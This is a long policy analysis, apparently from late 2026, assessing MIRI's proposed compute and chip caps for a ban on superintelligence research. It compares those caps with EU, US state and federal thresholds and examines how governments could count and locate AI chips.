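The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, halved every 8.4 months, with a wide margin of error of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A halving time of 8.4 months is a 2.7-fold reduction each year. A separate estimate, based on the price of running open models and adjusted for cheaper hardware, gives 3.2-fold a year.

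Most estimates that include newer models are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on one scale, finds fourfold to eightfold yearly gains, depending on which model family it uses for calibration. In a 2026 review, Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold when post-training is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

MIRI's researchers now think their original figure was too low. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the smallest training run that reached each score on a common index, using models from 2023 to 2025. It finds that the size of this run fell 16-fold to 60-fold each year. Its overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. As a check, the paper compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed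 it with about a tenth of the training compute.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the method was unreliable. He noted that the yearly rates for different scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, and that newer models may do well partly because developers train them for the tests. But he agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of catching up, and his forecast was similar to MIRI's. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 in September 2025 after a training run of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI expected a model to reach 65 within a year using 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and Shah expected it to take 3 × 10^23. The deadline has passed, but the forecasts are hard to check because the index has changed so much. By April 2026, the best proprietary models scored only 57 on it.

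Other work suggests that the fast rates would not carry over to small clusters under a ban. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the transformer itself, total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. It attributes much of the rest to better data and to distillation, in which a large model produces training material for a smaller one. It also gives the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI spent about $43,000 training in early 2019. The nanochat project now matches it for $73 in three hours on eight H100s, which the cap would allow. After the essay's rough adjustment for cheaper hardware, that is a hundredfold gain in seven years, or a little under twofold a year.

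Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, examined about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. On most of their six tests, the best score available for a given pretraining budget was fairly stable over time, but in mathematics it kept rising. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a freeze on compute might also make capabilities stagnate, although researchers with fixed hardware might turn to making better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

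*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) suggests the opposite. It finds that general algorithmic progress contributed little at the frontier, where more compute explains most of the gains. The largest effects were at modest levels of capability, which a sixteen-chip cluster could plausibly reach. The compute needed to reach those levels fell by as much as 8,000-fold.

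The right cap depends on how quickly small training runs catch up with existing models, and threefold looks too low for that rate. A rate between threefold and twentyfold fits the recent evidence better, though the estimates are poor. A ban would probably slow the rate even if some secret research continued, because nobody would be training stronger models for small developers to learn from. This slowdown would not occur in the years before a ban, and MIRI had imagined an agreement taking effect one to two years after it chose the thresholds.

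### What 10^24 FLOP buys in late 2026

Epoch AI publishes training compute for some models beside their scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch labels the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
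| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Runs of four to six times the Strict Threshold were therefore producing models close to GPT-5 within six months of its release. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute. Grok 4 is an easy comparison because xAI is widely thought to have used scale to make up for inefficient methods, but Kimi K2.5 also came within two points of GPT-5 on less than a tenth of its compute. GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that puts Kimi K2.5 about fifteen months behind.

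There is less evidence about models trained with 10^24 FLOP or less, because Epoch AI lists no training compute for most 2026 releases. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 2025, used about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported that a successor, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, scored 37 in April 2026 on an index where the best proprietary models scored 57. Only about 3 billion of the successor's parameters are active at a time. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text), training it on 55 trillion tokens would take about 10^24 FLOP. Developers of open models have usually reported using fewer tokens than that, so the model probably falls below the threshold.

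That estimate leaves out the computation that larger models may have used to generate the training data. The agreement would apparently not count this computation either, because it defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters. Generating text is ordinary inference, so a developer could do it in a monitored data centre and keep the training run under the limit.

None of these models is close to superintelligence, so MIRI's gamble on 10^24 FLOP looks safe for now. But MIRI chose that number for the algorithms of 2025, and the margin is already smaller. If algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 can achieve as much as 10^25 could when the agreement came out.

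### The objection that the cap is far too low

One commenter on the proposal argued that sixteen chips is much stricter than safety requires. The largest known training runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and have caused no catastrophe. At 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, sixteen H100s would need about 1,981 years to match one of those runs, far longer than any ban is likely to last. The commenter would allow about 64 H100s, which would need about 50 years to match one even if algorithms became ten times more efficient.

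The drafters replied that they and the commenter were mostly using different compute targets. The agreement bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is 1/500 of the commenter's figure and far below the thresholds in existing law. The drafters also thought it better to assume 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the time needed. With 8-bit arithmetic, 64 chips would cross the Strict Threshold in six months.

The reply is correct, but the disagreement then becomes where to set the threshold. If 5 × 10^26 is known to be safe, MIRI could raise the Strict Threshold to 10^26 and the cap to 1,600 chips and keep the same two-year delay, and undeclared clusters would be much easier to find. Kimi K2.5 is the best evidence against raising them. With the methods behind it, sixteen chips would take under twelve years to match Grok 4's score, if the model fitted in their memory, and 64 chips would take about three.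 The commenter's tenfold allowance for better algorithms was too small within months of Grok 4's release. A government that trusted the research ban completely could still choose a higher cap, but one that expected leaks would want the safety margin of the lower cap.

The cap could also be far too high. If someone discovered how to build superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, a single H100 could do it in 28 hours, and no limit on chips would help. MIRI can't rule this out, and the proposal's only protection against it is the ban on research.

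### Gaming cards and the meaning of "AI chip"

The annex that will define an AI chip will be hard to write because, as Scher and colleagues admit, no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. They propose to rely on total capacity instead, so any group of chips above the limit would need monitoring if its owner could set it up to train or run AI. This rule would close a loophole, but it would also cover hardware that people bought for other reasons.

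The book's online material originally compared the H100 with ordinary computers' CPUs and described AI chips as tens to thousands of times faster. Critics replied that graphics cards were the fair comparison, since their owners would reach the limit first. One of the drafters accepted that the best consumer cards were probably within a factor of ten of an H100. Some of Nvidia's desktop AI cards were within a factor of three, and the drafter expected the treaty to control those, but had only weak opinions about where to draw the line.

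*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), supports the critics on speed. It estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times faster than consumer GPUs in 2025, and about five times faster by 2035. High-end consumer cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs. If those ratios hold for the H100, about 48 gaming cards would match sixteen H100s for under $150,000, less than a third of the price. The memory test would set a slightly lower limit, since 40 cards with 32 gigabytes each use up the 1,280 gigabytes that the agreement allows.

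A household would not own that many, but a large gaming café or visual-effects studio might. These businesses would have to declare the machines or move them unless the annex made an exception. An exception based on how manufacturers market a card would be easy to write, and American export rules already work roughly this way. But it would give anyone planning a secret cluster a reason to buy gaming cards. IAPS found it very difficult to write a technical definition that chip designers could not get around, and recommended that the US government keep the marketing test for now.

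Owners might also try to train one model across many distant sites, each below the limit. For a single site, the capacity rule is workable at sixteen H100-equivalents, where it affects some businesses and very few homes. If the treaty body had to keep lowering the cap to offset better algorithms, the cap would cover ordinary gaming PCs within a few years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and consider it morally undesirable to try.

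## The cap compared with compute thresholds and hardware limits in law

The European Union and three American states have laws that give AI developers extra duties based on the size of their training runs. The US government also wrote two hardware rules, one on reporting large clusters and one on exporting chips, but has since dropped both. MIRI's limits are lower than nearly all of the thresholds in these laws and rules, usually by a factor of a hundred or more. MIRI's proposal would also forbid some training runs because of their size, which none of the laws does.

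### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Article 51 presumes that such a model is as capable as the most advanced ones if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Act then classes it as posing "systemic risk". The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left this threshold unchanged, as the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page shows.

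Companies that put these models on the EU market have to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The duty to notify the European Commission can arise before training has finished. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate the total compute it will use before starting the main training run, since by then it has planned its computing capacity. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. It must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the calculation.

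A provider can contest the classification but must supply the evidence, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model as capable as those above it.

The guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more compute than this and can produce language, or make images or video from text. The provider must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22, as the law firm Freshfields noted. The Commission raised it because its examples below 10^23 came from academic groups and non-profits that had trained them purely for research, and it did not think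 the Act should cover such models. MIRI's Monitored Threshold matches the draft figure of 10^22, so MIRI would require approval for many of the runs that the Commission decided to exclude.

The Commission also considers what a model can do. It lists a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP as outside the general-purpose rules, along with chess programs and speech transcribers trained with the same amount of computation. MIRI's drafts count any process that optimises an AI's parameters, so the weather model would be exactly at the Strict Threshold and its developers would need approval. If they used slightly more computation, they would need an exemption, which requires a two-thirds vote of the council in the draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website.

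The EU's duties began in August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require changes and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Shortly before these powers began, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* described technical discussions with companies, which officials had already been holding for a year, as the first tool of choice.

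### Three states and one number

California, New York and Illinois use a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that the states' threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. At the chip speed MIRI assumes, sixteen H100s would take about 200 years to perform 10^26 operations.

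California's SB 53 came first. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and the state's Attorney General enforces it through civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). It took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more compute than the law's threshold. The compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

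A frontier developer must publish a report on each such model when releasing it, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage.

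New York's RAISE Act was stricter at first. The original bill, as posted on the New York State Senate website, covered models that exceeded the 10^26 threshold and cost more than $100 million in compute. (MIRI's estimate of about $1 million for 10^24 FLOP implies roughly $100 million for 10^26.) It also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model, and it would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

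In 2026 the legislature replaced that text with one much closer to California's. The amendment uses California's $500 million revenue threshold to define large developers and reduces the penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act no longer covers distilled models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

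The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, goes further than California's law in one clause, which says that no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement mainly identifies the company, its addresses, its owners and its contacts. The clause therefore works as a register of developers rather than a licence, because training does not depend on an official's view of the model.

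Illinois's SB 315 imposes a similar filing requirement from January 2027, according to the engrossed bill on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* page. The law, which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the engrossed bill, the auditor checks whether a large developer has met its duties on safety frameworks and transparency. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the findings. A developer that wrongly put its training run below 10^26 operations might never be audited.

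These state laws may not last. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (April 2026) said the New York and California laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge, and noted that President Trump's policy framework called for federal law to override state rules on AI development.

### The order that counted clusters

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, came closest to the inventory of hardware that MIRI wants. It required any person or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, whatever its use. The order covered clusters in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second (Federal Register, 2023). It also required developers to report on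 models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

MIRI's cap converts to the same unit as follows:

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 = 1.584 × 10^16 operations per second

10^20 ÷ (1.584 × 10^16) ≈ 6,300

The order's reporting threshold was equivalent to about 101,000 H100s, roughly 6,300 times MIRI's cap. But Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order* noted that the order did not make clear which number format companies should use. If officials had counted 8-bit operations, the threshold would have been about 50,500 H100s, or roughly 3,200 times the cap.

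The order and the cap also have different purposes. A cluster at the order's reporting line, running at its full rated speed, could reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days. Under the order, the government would have learned who could train a frontier model within weeks. MIRI set its cap so that nobody could have a dangerous amount of hardware without being monitored. An owner with 100,000 H100s would have been just under the order's line and could have finished a 10^24-operation run in less than three hours.

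The Commerce Department did administer part of the order, relying on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require reports and inspect companies' records and premises for national defence. On 26 January 2024, within the order's 90-day deadline, the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop large models.

*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, September 2024) proposed a permanent reporting system. Companies would have had to report every quarter on the models and clusters they had or planned to build in the next six months, and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to file seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed.

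Commerce never finalized the proposal. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and three days later he issued a second order that described the earlier policies as barriers to American innovation in AI. The reporting system ended because the new administration disagreed with its purpose, so its end is not evidence that companies couldn't count their clusters. There is also limited evidence that they could, because the survey went to model developers and cluster owners in general never had to report regularly.

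### The rule that rationed exports

In its last week, the Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Companies in the United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could get advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get essentially none. Most countries were in the third group, which could buy a limited number.

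Each country in the large middle group, which included India, Poland, Switzerland and Israel, had an allocation for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), or about 50,000 H100s. MIRI also gives its cap in TPP, which adjusts for precision. Data-centre companies that met security standards could apply for a status that let them import more.

The rule also exempted small orders. A buyer in the middle group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, and these chips did not count against the country's allocation. MIRI's cap is 253,440 TPP, so the exemption was 106 times the amount of hardware that MIRI would let anyone keep without monitoring. On MIRI's assumptions about speed, 1,700 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about a week.

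Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with the dozens of countries in its second tier. Officials therefore never had to keep a running total of chips for each country, and nobody learned whether they could. The United States still controls chip exports, and later measures, such as the January 2026 export rule and the Chip Security Act, deal with the conditions for selling particular chips abroad.

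The third objection came from governments in the middle group, which resented a limit that did not apply to the United States. The November agreement would avoid that complaint by treating American and Chinese chips alike. But the American and Chinese governments would run the council, and other governments might see this as a new second tier.

### The figures side by side

The second column of numbers compares each training threshold with MIRI's Strict Threshold, and each hardware limit with its sixteen-chip cap.

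| Rule | Figure | Relative to MIRI's limit | What happens above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training runs** | | | | |
| MIRI, Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | 1/100 | Approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP | 1/10 | Documentation and copyright duties | In use |
| MIRI, Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | 1 | Training banned | Proposal |
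| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | 10 | Notification, testing and risk reduction | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | 100 | Publication and incident reports | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | 100 | The same, plus registration | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | 100 | The same, plus registration and audits | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
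| Executive Order 14110, models | 10^26 operations | 100 | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| **Hardware** | | | | |
| MIRI, sixteen-chip cap | 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second | 1 | Chips move to a declared facility | Proposal |
| AI Diffusion Rule, small orders | About 1,700 H100s a year per buyer | 106 | A licence, or a share of the country's allocation | Rescinded May 2025 |
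| AI Diffusion Rule, country allocation | About 50,000 H100s over three years | 3,100 | Special authorisation | Rescinded May 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10^20 operations per second | 6,300 | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |

### Duties for developers and limits on owners

All four current laws let a training run go ahead. California requires a company that plans to use 10^27 operations to publish a framework and to report on the model when it releases it, but the company doesn't need permission to start training. The EU can have a model withdrawn from its market, but by then the model exists, and its developer may still be able to use it elsewhere. MIRI objects to the existence of a superintelligent model, so withdrawing one from the market would come too late.

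MIRI's chip rule also covers owners who never train a model. A film studio that bought 24 H100s to render special effects would have no duties under any of the four laws, because it trains no large models. Under MIRI's drafts it would have to put the chips in a declared facility and accept monitoring. The two abandoned American rules depended on hardware alone, as MIRI's does, but the executive order only required owners to report their clusters, and the Diffusion Rule controlled sales across borders without limiting what an American company could keep at home.

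There is decent evidence that governments can define a compute threshold in law and get large companies to work with it. The European Commission has answered many of the questions that the treaty body would face, such as how precisely to report a training run's compute, what to do when an estimate turns out wrong, and which later changes count as part of the same model. Negotiators of MIRI's proposed treaty could borrow many of those answers, and could also use total processing performance (TPP), which exporters already calculate.

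The same record is poor evidence that companies would obey a prohibition. Obeying the present laws costs little compared with training a model above 10^26 operations, and a company that obeys them keeps the model. Under MIRI's ban, obeying would mean giving up the model, and such models are most of the leading developers' business. A company might file accurate reports for years and still cheat if the government banned its model. Export controls are a better test because they deny people chips that they want and can pay for, and smugglers have evaded them.

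### Is training compute a good legal trigger?

For both legislators and MIRI, the main practical advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it starts. The Commission also values compute as a measure because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, which providers can estimate fairly easily. A high threshold spares small companies, since few can spend $100 million on a training run.

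The Commission concedes that training compute is "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, GPT-5 would be below the threshold in all three states, while Grok 4, which scored lower, would be well above it. California would therefore not require a transparency report on GPT-5 from OpenAI, although OpenAI would still be a frontier developer if it had ever begun a training run above the threshold. Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as high as GPT-5, falls below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, which is lower than the states'.

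Defenders of thresholds reply that they are only needed to identify which models deserve a closer look. This is a good defense of the EU's threshold, because the EU can designate a model that the threshold misses and release one that it catches by mistake. California has no equivalent power, though its legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies might become dangerous and need another law. The defense is weaker for MIRI's Strict Threshold, above which training is banned. If the EU wrongly includes a weather model, the developer can contest this in writing, but under MIRI's draft it may have to abandon the project unless ten or more governments vote for an exemption. Experience with existing thresholds therefore supports MIRI's reporting threshold of 10^22 better than its ban at 10^24.

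Another objection is that developers can get more capability from less training compute. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as ways this undermines the EU's threshold. Counting more kinds of compute solves part of the problem. California includes reinforcement learning in the total. The AI Act's recitals, which explain how to read its articles, also include compute used to generate synthetic training data. MIRI's agreement apparently leaves that out, but copying the EU's wording could close the gap. New York removed the clause on distilled models from its law, so a company there can use a frontier model to train a smaller one that the law doesn't cover.

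Better algorithms are harder to account for, because no method of counting compute captures them. If they cut the compute a model needs by a factor of three each year, as MIRI assumes, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 would need about 8 × 10^23 in December 2026. By this calculation, the 10^24 FLOP of MIRI's Strict Threshold can now produce a slightly better model than the EU's threshold of 10^25 could when the law began.

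Legislators can change the numbers, and the AI Act requires the Commission to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. But the EU and MIRI would probably move them in opposite directions. The EU's threshold is meant to identify models that match the most advanced ones, and the Commission expects that level to rise. If developers keep using more compute, 10^25 FLOP will cover many models that are no longer near the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must likewise recommend each year how to keep the definition of a frontier model up to date. MIRI is worried about a fixed level of danger that training runs can reach with less and less compute, so its thresholds have to fall. A government that adopted MIRI's limits could not rely on the update procedures in current law, because these are designed to track the industry's growing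 use of compute.

Regulators also depend on developers for the figures. The EU can fine a company that fails to notify it of a run, but only if it finds out about the run. California's reviewers must consider whether people other than the developer could verify a definition, which suggests that the legislature saw the problem. MIRI's approach makes reports easier to check, because officials who know how many chips a company has and how long it ran them can calculate the largest run it could have completed. A chip limit also restricts everything the hardware does, including generating synthetic data, so it doesn't depend on how the law defines training. For small unmonitored clusters, a chip limit is a better trigger than a training threshold if officials can find the chips.

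Some critics would rather regulate companies than models, and the states have partly done so with their $500 million revenue test. Revenue is easy to check and does not change when algorithms improve, so it works well in laws aimed at a few large firms that want to stay in business. But a military laboratory has no revenue, and neither does a new company in its first year, even if it has many chips. MIRI needs a rule that covers both, so it counts hardware, even though this burdens people who use the same chips for other work.

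## Counting, finding and registering the world's AI chips

A limit on chips can only work if governments can find them. Researchers have a fair idea of how many AI chips exist and which countries hold them, and most of the capacity is probably in large data centres that would be hard to hide. They know much less about small clusters. Smugglers have also moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China despite American export controls, the closest thing so far to a real test of whether a government can track this hardware.

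### How many chips there are

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Excluding other data centre equipment, these would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. A later Epoch article, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, puts the number sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million and estimates that 16 million of these were running, assuming installation takes about three months.

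The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy the new H100. If the total stock has kept pace with sales, it will reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Google's chips alone added about 2 million in the third quarter of the year. A search that began a year later would have to account for more than twice as much capacity, although the number of physical chips grows more slowly because each new model is faster.

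Chipmakers rarely publish sales by model, so Epoch works backwards from revenue. For Nvidia, it takes the revenue the company reports from AI computing, divides it among chip models using executives' comments to investors, and then divides each share by an estimated price. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's B300 in the third quarter of 2025 work out as follows:

$23.3 billion ÷ $43,000 per chip ≈ 541,000 chips

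541,000 chips × 2.53 ≈ 1.37 million H100-equivalents

The 2.53 is the ratio of the B300's peak speed on 8-bit numbers to the H100's. Epoch's 90% interval for this estimate is 461,000 to 638,000 chips, and its width comes mostly from uncertainty about the price.

Nvidia has provided one good check on Epoch AI's model. Its chief executive said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million newer Blackwell chips, excluding sales to China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. That is close enough for a study of the industry, but the Blackwell shortfall of 460,000 chips amounts to more than a million H100-equivalents, and an inspector who relied on this method could miss that much hardware.

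The other estimates are weaker. Google does not disclose how many chips it buys, so Epoch AI infers the number from the revenue of its supplier, Broadcom, and from a model of production costs. For Huawei, Epoch combines analysts' estimates. Most of Epoch's intervals span a factor of about two, according to its *AI Chip Sales* page. The counts also leave out gaming cards and smaller chipmakers, and do not subtract retired chips.

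A treaty body would be in a better position than Epoch to count chips, because governments could require manufacturers such as Nvidia to hand over their sales records, which show how many chips they have shipped. This would work less well for manufacturers whose governments did not cooperate fully. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China. American officials would therefore depend on a Chinese company's records for a growing share of the chips that worry them most.

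### Which countries and sites hold them

About 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. These shares, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, are based on customs records. The two countries together have about four-fifths of the hardware, so MIRI's choice of them as the agreement's first two members makes sense.

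Ownership is concentrated too, with five American cloud companies holding an estimated 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of who owns the rest, but the owners include other large companies as well as the universities, start-ups and small firms that MIRI's sixteen-chip cap would affect.

The largest sites are growing faster than the total. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 now has about 1.5 million. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has roughly 100,000, about 7% as many.

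For the full range of cluster sizes, MIRI relies on *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025), which compiled a dataset of about 500 clusters from public sources, partly by using a language model to extract names, owners and chip counts from web articles. The paper found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months and that American companies dominated. It estimated that its dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. The gaps are probably worst in China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) who used Epoch's cluster data treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

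Scher and colleagues fitted a Pareto distribution to this dataset. In such a distribution, the number of clusters above a given size falls by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in size. Suppose, for illustration, that the factor is three and the largest cluster has a million H100-equivalents. Clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents would then be about 4% of those above the sixteen-chip limit but hold about 91% of the capacity. Those above 1,000 would hold nearly 98%. This concentration is why MIRI expects governments to secure most chips within days even if most clusters take much longer to find.

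The conclusion about large sites is sound, and the ownership figures support it independently. The estimate for small clusters is much less reliable. Public data will tend to miss them, because companies usually announce giant data centres but a laboratory doesn't announce that it has bought three servers. Even a small share of the world's chips is a lot of hardware. One per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000, and 1,000 would be enough for a banned training run.

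### The staged search

MIRI's plan for finding chips starts before the agreement takes effect. Governments would already be tracking domestic clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents. AI companies that expected the agreement could install tamper-proof cameras and network bandwidth limits in advance, so that inspectors would only have to check them.

On the first day, the authorities would register every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents and send staff to the major data centres to stop anyone removing chips. By day 10, they would have located the clusters above 1,000, using server makers' sales records and interviews with people who build and maintain data centres. Meanwhile, foreign inspectors would visit sites with unusually high power use, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants, in case someone had converted one into a data centre.

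The deadline for clusters of more than 100 chips is day 100. At this stage investigators would turn to start-ups and research organisations, and inspectors would accompany chips from smaller clusters to shared facilities. Clusters of 16 to 100 chips would take until the second year. Single chips would never have to be registered.

Scher and colleagues rated how useful each method would be to a government searching its own territory:

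| Method | 10,000 and above | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting by owners | High | High | High | High |
| Sales records | High | High | Some | Some |
| Inspections | High | High | High | Some |
| Interviews and informants | High | High | High | Some |
| Satellite and aerial images | High | Some | – | – |
| Electricity use | Some | – | – | – |
| Whistleblowers | Some | Some | Some | Some |
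| Payments to owners | – | Some | High | High |
| Black-market monitoring | – | Some | High | High |
| Sting operations | – | – | High | High |
| Location reports from chip software | – | – | Some | Some |

These ratings are judgements that nobody has tested with a trial search, but they follow from how much power the chips use. An H100 draws 700 watts, and a data centre typically uses about twice as much power as its chips, so a site with 10,000 H100s needs some 14 megawatts. A cluster of sixteen needs about 22 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an ordinary commercial building. Newer chips do more work per watt, so searches based on power will gradually get harder.

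The ratings are different for a government checking on another country. Whistleblowers are rated highly useful for sites of every size, because even a well-guarded state project would employ many people and foreign inspectors have few other ways to hear about it. Power monitoring is also rated higher for large sites, since governments can share electricity data without revealing many secrets. Sting operations are left out because running them in another country would violate its sovereignty.

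For small clusters, most of the highly rated methods depend on people coming forward or on the authorities already having a suspect. Owners who want to comply will report their chips, and some others will accept payment. The authorities have to find the rest through sales records, informants or the black market. Mandatory reporting gets a high rating even for clusters of sixteen chips, which seems generous because it finds only the owners who report.

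The timetable is also optimistic for mid-sized clusters. In their commentary on Article V, Scher and colleagues write that data centres with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, that 1,000 is "unclear", and that below 100 it may become quite difficult. Ten days for every cluster above 1,000 chips is plausible only if governments have done most of the work beforehand.

The two-year schedule also conflicts with Article V's 120-day deadline. The first register would be missing many of the clusters between 16 and 100, and a government that updated it every 90 days would file about six more versions within the two years. Scher and colleagues mention staged deadlines as an alternative, starting with the largest data centres, but warn that these could give states more opportunities to hide chips. That risk is real, but if honest governments cannot meet the deadline, inspectors would find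 it hard to tell an incomplete search from a deliberate omission.

### Smuggling as a test

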